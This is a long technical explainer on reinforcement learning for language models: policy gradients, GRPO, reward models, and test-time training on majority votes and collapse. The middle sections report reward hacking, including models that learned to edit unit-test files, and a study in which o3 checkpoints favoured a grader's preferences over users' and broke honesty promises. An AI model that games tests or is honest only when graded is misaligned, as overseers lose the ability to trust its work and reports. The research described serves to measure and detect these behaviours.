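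Rewards carry less information than answers, and they can also make learning computationally harder. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that some tasks remain intractable for reinforcement learning even when the learner has a tool that solves the associated prediction problems. In the paper's construction, as with the lock, an efficient learner almost never reaches a reward.

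### Few bits, but the relevant ones

Long tasks yield little information for the computation they need, even at a 50% success rate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks at the limit of current systems' abilities, where one attempt may take a million tokens. Marking such an attempt pass or fail gives less than one bit per million tokens, and about a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

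Yet reinforcement learning often improves a language model noticeably within ten updates, as the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out. The essay speculatively suggests that most of the information in pretraining concerns details that don't matter for the task, such as the exact wording of a sentence, while a reward concerns only success. This would also explain why reinforcement learning needs a strong pretrained model, since a few relevant bits can select and refine abilities the model nearly has but can't teach it a language from scratch.

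Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want, so that some of its later attempts succeed. According to the essay, exploration itself is still far from solved.

### The policy gradient

To learn from rewards, a program has to turn a score into a change in the model. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $r(y)$ be the reward. The expected reward is

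$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y).$$

Its gradient is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises it fastest. Since $\nabla \ln \pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr],$$

where the average runs over the model's own answers. A program can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling answers and scoring them. It doesn't need a formula for the reward, which can come from a game result or a software test.

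Subtracting a fixed number $b$ from every reward leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ln\pi_\theta] = \nabla 1 = 0$. The difference $r(y) - b$ is called the advantage. Setting $b$ near the average reward makes the estimate less noisy, and the update then makes better-than-average answers more probable and worse ones less probable.

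Supervised learning uses the same term, $\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$, but with a weight of 1 on answers that someone else supplied. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts both kinds of training into one formula. Within it, methods differ in whose answers they use, where the score comes from and how the score sets the weight.

### GRPO, with one group of four answers

The older method PPO trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the reward and provide the baseline $b$. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces that network with a group average:

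1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Score each one.
3. Give answer $i$ the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, calculated within the group.
4. Make every token of the above-average answers more probable and every token of the others less probable. GRPO limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference version.

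Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 four times and only the first answer is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 340 + 78 = 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 320 + 68 = 388 | 0 | −0.58 |

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) notes that every token in an answer gets the same weight, whatever its role in the reasoning. The second and third answers therefore lower the probability of the correct step "340". But this step also occurs in the first answer, so its total weight is 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58, or +0.58, while the wrong step "320" gets −0.58. After "340 +", the correct "68" gets +1.73 and each of the wrong numbers gets −0.58. Comparing several answers thus partly solves the problem of assigning credit to individual steps. It fails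 when an answer reaches 408 through two errors that cancel, because GRPO reinforces both errors.

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With $N$ answers and a success rate of $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

For groups of 16, that is nearly 100% at a success rate of one half, 15% at a success rate of 1%, and 1.6% at the lock's rate of 1 in 1,024. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often sample far more answers per question with GRPO than with PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

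*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) tries to keep the success rate near one half. When a group is mixed but has far more of one result than the other, the method starts new attempts partway through saved ones and trains the model only on the new part. On the lock, starting with nine switches already right would raise the success rate from 1 in 1,024 to one half. But the method needs saved attempts from mixed groups, so it can't help with tasks on which every attempt fails.

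### What a true reward can buy

In Go, the rules determine who has won, so the reward is the ground truth. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game from the rules alone by playing against itself. Before each move it searched ahead, and its network learned to predict both the move the search chose and the eventual winner. The search gave the network something to learn from at every move, instead of only one result per game. Playing itself also kept the chance of winning near one half, where each result is most informative.

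For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on games played by human experts. That network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, yet the self-taught program beat it within a day of training. Demis Hassabis and David Silver of DeepMind wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", Scientific American reported. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can easily play millions of games and nobody disputes who won.

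Mathematics and programming come close to this when a program can check the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek trained with GRPO from a pretrained model, without demonstrations of reasoning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. The run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, so the model learned from about 5.3 million correctness marks, each carrying at most one bit of information. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives.

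Some of this gain may come from making existing abilities more reliable. *DeepSeekMath* sampled several answers per question from a model before and after reinforcement learning. The most common answer was right more often after training, but the share of questions with at least one right answer didn't rise. This result comes from one small model in early 2024, and it may not hold for longer training or for methods that explore better.

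Checkable rewards can also come from a proof checker or, as Yang and colleagues note, from an observable change, such as a new file that an agent was supposed to create. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no such test, and the consequences of an agent's decision may appear only much later.

### Rougher rewards

For tasks that no program can check, people or models can compare two answers, and a reward model can learn scores from the comparisons. The usual Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a score and that a judge prefers A to B with probability

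$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose judges prefer summary A to summary B 90% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. The score of A is then $\ln 9$, or 2.2, above that of B, and B's is $\ln 3$, or 1.1, above that of C. If C scores 0, B scores 1.1 and A scores 3.3, and the model predicts that judges will prefer A to C 96% of the time. Adding 100 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, which is why they can't show whether any of the summaries is good. (T-REX applies the same formula to ranked demonstrations.)

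The scores also reflect the judges' biases. For DeepSeek-R1, the judge was another language model, DeepSeek-V3. It assessed each pair of answers four times, in random order, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. They also made sure the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

Developers can also write a reward by hand. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so R1's developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reasoning became easier to read, but performance fell slightly.

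Partial rewards score individual steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes process supervision, which gives a reward at every step, from outcome supervision, which reveals only the total reward at the end. In *DeepSeekMath*'s tests, GRPO worked better with step-by-step scores than with a single score per answer. However, according to *VeriGate* (2026), step-by-step scores usually come from a learned model, which can be biased and which a policy can learn to exploit. Rewards can also come from majority votes among a model's own answers.

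### How a higher score can mean a worse answer

A learned or hand-written reward is a proxy for the intended goal. It can be accurate on nearly all ordinary answers and still be dangerous to optimise. Suppose the true quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a grader measures it exactly. One answer in 1,000 is worthless but exploits a flaw in the grader and gets a score of 2. A program samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

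| Answers sampled | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

At first, selecting for the score improves quality, because most high-scoring answers are good. With more selection, the highest-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be an exploit. The average score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the score seems to be making steady progress. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because an exploit that the model finds by chance gets a large advantage and becomes more common with every update. Random errors in the reward are a different problem, because the learner can't reliably seek them out.

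The penalty for moving away from a reference model limits the damage, much as a small $n$ does here. Another remedy is to update the reward model, which learned from an earlier policy's answers, because training changes the answers the policy produces. DAgger addresses the same shift in distribution for expert advice. *DeepSeekMath* retrains the reward model on the current policy's answers, mixed with 10% of older data.

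DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. But checkable rewards, such as those for passing unit tests, are also proxies. A program that passes its tests may still be wrong, and a model with access to the tests can change them. Redwood Research rewarded two models for passing unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

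### Reward-seeking

Researchers call behaviour like this reward hacking. A model can learn one such trick without developing a general tendency to do whatever scores well, which is called reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured it by changing what a model believes about the grader:

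1. Write thousands of articles, memos and other documents set in a world where the grader rewards one coding style, such as double quotes, and the company's leadership prefers the opposite style.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses double quotes.

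If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the other party and $f$ the style, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents must also include the users' opposite preference. If they mentioned only the grader's preference for double quotes, the model might infer that users like them too. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may treat the statements as false or detect that it is being tested.

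Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average grader gap grew during training, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little.

A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it couldn't complete the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the share of promises that each checkpoint broke:

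| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before training on any documents, so the documents didn't make the model dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result.

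Redwood's two models provide a separate check. Their training taught them to edit tests, a narrow trick that the documents never mentioned, yet the average grader gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader.

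The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and the increase was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The documents also needed many adjustments before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the documents didn't change its beliefs. Still, the honesty result is a serious reason for caution about relying on test scores. A model that is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty will pass an honesty test, and more training with a grader may only teach it what graders reward.

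### Which kind of supervision to pay for

The best choice depends on how good the learner already is. Suppose a demonstration of the lock takes as much effort as 100 attempts. A beginner would need about 1,024 attempts to open the lock once, so the demonstration saves effort. It isn't worthwhile for the learner that succeeds 35% of the time, which needs only about three attempts. Demonstrations are therefore most useful early on, or wherever success is too rare for the learner to learn from rewards.

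Comparisons make sense when people can recognise good work more easily than they can produce it. For example, a reader may know which of two summaries is clearer without being able to write either. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, but a reward model trained on comparisons can score millions of further answers. A checkable reward is the best choice when checking takes few resources, the check is hard to fool, and the learner already succeeds sometimes. Such a reward can help the learner outperform any demonstrator.

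Most large projects need all three because different parts of the job meet different conditions. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Use reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, format and a consistent language.
3. Sample new answers, keep the good ones, and fine-tune on these together with examples of writing and other tasks.
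4. Use reinforcement learning again, with checkable rewards for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The final stage used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that the order matters too, since the model's reasoning has to be solid before it is safe to train it on a less reliable reward.

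An expert's help and a reward can also work together within a single attempt. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out a weakness of DAgger, which counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Once a car has driven off a cliff, the expert would just steer straight, which is easy to imitate. A learner that only tries to agree with the expert might therefore drive off the cliff.

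AggreVaTe lets the learner drive until a random moment and try one action, then has the expert finish the drive. The action's score is the total cost from that moment on. This makes credit assignment much easier, because the learner's later mistakes can't affect the score. If even the expert can't avoid a crash afterwards, the action gets a very bad score, so the learner finds out how much worse it is to drive off a cliff than to drive in a slightly crooked line.

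## Rewards made from a model's agreement with itself

Where a developer has neither an answer key nor a test, a program can compare a model's answers with one another and reward those that agree. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced this as test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the very questions it will be tested on, but never sees their answers:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question.
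2. Treat the most common final answer as correct, even if fewer than half of the samples agree on it.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample that matches it and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model by GRPO on 32 of the samples, then repeat with new samples from the updated model.

The methods that infer labels from consistency choose one set of labels before training, whereas TTRL takes a new vote after every update. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 4.6% to 10.0%, but on a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

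### A vote that is right and a vote that is wrong

Suppose a model computes 17 × 24 in 32 samples, and 18 of them give 408, 10 give 398 and 4 give other answers. The vote picks 408, the correct answer, so every sample gets the same reward as it would from an answer key.

Now swap the first two counts. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, use the same split to show what a wrong majority does. With GRPO's formula, the advantages are:

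| Final answer | Samples | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 (wrong) | 18 | +0.88 | −0.67 |
| 408 (right) | 10 | −1.13 | +1.48 |
| Others (wrong) | 4 | −1.13 | −0.67 |

When the majority answer is wrong, the update makes it more common and the right answer rarer, so the next vote will probably be wrong by a larger margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if training maximises this reward for a single question, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. This is the same confirmation bias that occurs in self-training. It also happens in practice. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes competition problems that a small model got right by majority vote before training but failed to solve afterwards, and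 attributes the failures to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

A wrong vote still gives the right reward to some samples. The four "other" answers above are wrong and correctly get 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit", and it is common on hard problems, where wrong answers are scattered. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote was right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The second figure is high partly because most of the model's answers were wrong. It got about 13% right, so a reward of 0 for every answer would have been correct about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it.

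### Agreement, self-certainty and low entropy

A vote compares final answers and ignores how the model reached them. Other self-made rewards use the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token. If there are $V$ possible tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_V$, two common measures are

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j, \qquad \text{self-certainty} = -\frac1V\sum_{j}\ln(V p_j),$$

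averaged over all the positions in an answer. A developer can reward low entropy or high self-certainty. Both favour confident text, but they can disagree. With four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001 give 0.71 and 2.42. The first case is better by entropy, because one token clearly leads. The second is better by self-certainty, which depends heavily on how firmly the model rules out the unlikely tokens. As Yang and colleagues point out, low entropy is not a probability of being correct.

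In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with self-certainty as the only reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, while rewards based on true answers and on votes each raised it to 63.6%. On programming problems, which weren't in the training data, self-certainty raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, and the other two rewards lowered it slightly. Unlike voting, self-certainty also works for text without a final answer that a program could compare.

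### How can a vote improve later votes?

A vote shows which answer the model already gives most often, and adds no information about whether that answer is right. Yet training with the vote as the reward raised the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, with 64 samples per question. Training therefore did more than reinforce each question's initial majority answer, which could have raised the accuracy of single answers only to that of the initial vote.

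Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of questions. Each training step adds up the gradients from many questions to update one shared set of parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, so a wrong vote has little effect on its own question. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 of the questions they analysed, but they calculated that the combined update would make correct answers more likely on 82% of those.

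Training on some questions may improve answers to others partly by teaching the model simple habits. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers to the easiest MATH-500 problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After TTRL they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose from 26% to 71%. Part of that gain probably came from learning to finish and state an answer, which helps on every question.

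### Why independent errors cancel

Wilson and colleagues found that each question pushes Qwen3-4B-Base about 6 times as far in a direction of its own as in a direction that all questions share. If the shared push is 1 unit per question, it adds up to 256 units over 256 questions. The separate pushes point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving about $6\sqrt{256} = 96$ units. Errors from wrong votes also mostly cancel if they point in unrelated directions.

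To make this precise, Wilson and colleagues split the update from votes into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp.$$

Here $G_{\text{true}}$ is the update that true answers would have produced from the same samples. The shrinkage $\beta$ only makes the step shorter. The remainder $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to $G_{\text{true}}$, and its length divided by that of $G_{\text{true}}$ is the misdirection $R$. After 20 steps of training Qwen3-4B-Base on votes, the shrinkage was 0.02 and the misdirection 0.24, so the update pointed about 14 degrees away from the true one.

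For a batch of $B$ questions, a share $\varepsilon$ of which have a wrong majority, the misdirection follows from

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

The typical lengths of one question's sideways error and of its true gradient are $s_e$ and $s_g$. The average alignment between different questions is $\rho_e$ for the errors and $\rho_g$ for the true gradients, where 0 means unrelated directions. Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, $s_e = s_g$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$:

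| Questions per batch | Misdirection with independent errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Misdirection with shared errors ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 |

Larger batches remove independent errors completely but hardly reduce shared ones.

### Testing the account on five models

Wilson and colleagues compared update directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Even two updates based on true answers don't match exactly if they come from different questions. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and compared an update from one half with an update from the other:

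| Model | True answers against true answers | Votes against true answers | Estimated cosine without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

An estimated cosine can slightly exceed 1 by chance. The update from the vote agreed with the update from true answers about as well as two updates from true answers agreed with each other. The comparison leaves out questions on which the model's samples were all right or all wrong, because true answers produce no update there. The vote can still reward a wrong answer on those questions. When the researchers included them for Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated cosine stayed close to 1, but the misdirection within an actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

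The strongest evidence comes from corrupting true rewards on purpose. Wilson and colleagues reversed a share of the rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by a common rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right:

| Share of rewards reversed | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
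| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping each reward at random with probability $\varepsilon$ only shortens the expected step, by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. Random labelling mistakes weaken the signal in ordinary classification by the same factor. With the common rule, reversing 30% of the rewards was enough to turn the update slightly away from the true direction.

Self-certainty is more vulnerable than a vote because it favours the same style of answer on every question. The cosine similarity between its update and the true update was 0.90 for this model but only 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B, mostly because self-certainty also depended on answer length.

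### True answers still end ahead

Training on votes and training on true answers gave different results, even though their directions matched at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base each way, with the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, the average accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of a 64-sample majority rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers.

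Training on votes mostly made the model's existing best answers more frequent, as the older explanation would predict, but it also corrected some wrong majority answers. The initial majority was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems, none of which the researchers deliberately trained on. Training on votes corrected 13 of these (20%), compared with 7% from drawing new samples. So training on some questions improved answers to others, but in this run the gain was much smaller than the rise from 66.4% to 85.2%, which came from longer training on the test questions.

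The researchers can't fully explain the remaining gap. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close it. They did find that errors from different steps were slightly aligned, which made the errors accumulate a little faster than independent ones would. The runs were short and covered only one model.

### Longer training and weaker models

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models for hundreds of steps on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They weakened the supervision in three ways:

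- **Few examples.** With true answers to only eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got nearly all eight right after 55 steps, and had gained 10.8 points by then.
- **Wrong answers in the key.** The researchers replaced the true answer to some questions with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models coped well when this affected up to 30% of questions. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse at 50%.
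- **No key at all.** Votes helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. In science, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Training on self-certainty eventually collapsed in every setting.

The variety of a model's answers before training didn't predict success, and Llama's answers were more varied. Faithful reasoning, meaning that the written steps support the final answer, was a better predictor. Llama often gave correct answers that its reasoning didn't justify, which suggests that it was memorising them.

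Rahman and colleagues then tried to improve a Llama base model's reasoning before reinforcement learning. They trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved the model in all three settings, including with votes. Training on only the final solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect with few examples or votes. This supports their explanation, although training on long worked solutions changes more than the faithfulness of the model's reasoning, and another language model judged which reasoning was faithful.

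These results don't necessarily contradict the gradient test, because the two mostly measure different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues examined single updates and 20 steps of training, in which the model saw about 5,000 different questions once each. Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 questions in batches of 64, so by step 500 the model had seen each about 31 times. Wilson and colleagues expect problems when a model keeps training on the same questions until its errors add up.

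Llama's result is harder to explain, because its votes passed the gradient test but failed in training. A likely reason is that the test uses true answers as its standard. If true answers mainly teach a model to memorise, a vote that produces the same update will do no better.

### Gains from random rewards

Rahman and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 in which random or even incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as true ones. However, techniques that succeeded with one family of models often failed with another. Wilson and colleagues report that Qwen models in particular benefit from rewards unrelated to correctness.

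This is surprising because a random reward favours no answer on average, and in the gradient test its update was almost unrelated to the true one. Any consistent gain must come from something else, such as GRPO's limits on each update. Wilson and colleagues also mention contamination, which means that test problems appeared in the model's pretraining data. An improvement in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that a new self-made reward carries information. A better test would include a second run with random rewards and a model from another family.

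### Collapse

A model can earn the highest possible reward for agreement by answering "0" to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw nearly this behavior in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes among its own answers to 17,398 competition problems. For the first 400 to 600 steps, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with true answers, then fell sharply. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

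Repeated questions were probably not the cause, because with 16 problems per step, the model had seen only about half of the set when its accuracy peaked. Giving the same answer to every question is the extreme case of a shared error, because it raises the reward on all questions at once. Training can lead the model to this error even if the errors in its votes are nearly independent at first.

Training on small sets of questions seems safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its samples soon agreed on each problem. All samples then got the same reward, so learning stopped before the model found a universal answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that training on small sets avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. On larger sets, performance rose and then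 fell with every self-made reward they tested. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and less on the details of the method.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of their problems, about 174, with their true answers. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same training step as on the other test sets, so a small labelled set was enough to choose when to stop.

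Two of their other repairs need no true answers. One takes all the votes before training and never updates them, which removes the reward for becoming more uniform. This kept training stable and worked about as well as fresh votes. It may have a drawback, since Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the untrained model gave only 63% of the true update at step 20, compared with 98% for current votes. The other repair trains only on the third of the problems with the largest initial majorities, which greatly delayed the collapse.

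TRUER uses a few true answers to correct the votes themselves. Shen and colleagues train a second model, the rectifier, to judge solutions to a small set of problems with known answers. They give extra weight to wrong majorities and correct minorities. The rectifier then stays fixed while the main model trains on other problems:

1. Show the rectifier a solution that reaches the most common answer.
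2. If the rectifier accepts it, reward that answer as usual.
3. If the rectifier rejects it, check the second most common answer, and reward that one if it passes.
4. If neither passes, give no reward for this question.

In the example with 18 wrong answers, rejecting 398 and accepting 408 would restore exactly the rewards from the answer key. For Qwen3-1.7B on 40 competition problems, accuracy over three runs averaged 55.4% with rewards from votes, 60.0% with TRUER and 64.7% with rewards from true answers. The TRUER runs used a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, as the rectifier. In one run with a rectifier the same size as the main model, the gain was only one point, so part of the benefit may come from consulting a stronger model. Training the rectifier also matters, since an untrained one gave slightly worse results than votes alone on AIME 2024.

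### Detecting collapse without an answer key

A developer without any true answers can still watch for several signs:

- **A sudden jump in agreement together with a sudden move away from the original model.** Shafayat and colleagues saw both exactly when accuracy began to fall. A slow rise in agreement is normal, and Wilson and colleagues saw one even in training on true answers.
- **The same final answer to unrelated questions.** A program can count the different answers to a few hundred varied problems. A sharp fall in that number is a direct sign of collapse.
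- **Unreadable reasoning.** Random text before a confident answer suggests that the answer no longer depends on the question.
- **Very early saturation.** Rahman and colleagues recommend tracking how quickly the training reward levels off, because the models that reached this point soonest usually learned the least.

He et al. suggest testing a model before the main training by doing a short run with a self-made reward and counting the steps until the model collapses. They found that this number predicts how much the model gains from reinforcement learning.

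These signs reveal a model that has stopped solving problems, but they can miss one that has come to make the same ordinary mistakes every time. In the example, agreement rises to 32 out of 32 whether the model settles on 398 or 408. The only way to catch such mistakes is to check some answers independently, and the most useful ones to check are those that have recently become unanimous. If 10% of these are wrong, a random sample of 30 will contain at least one error 96% of the time.
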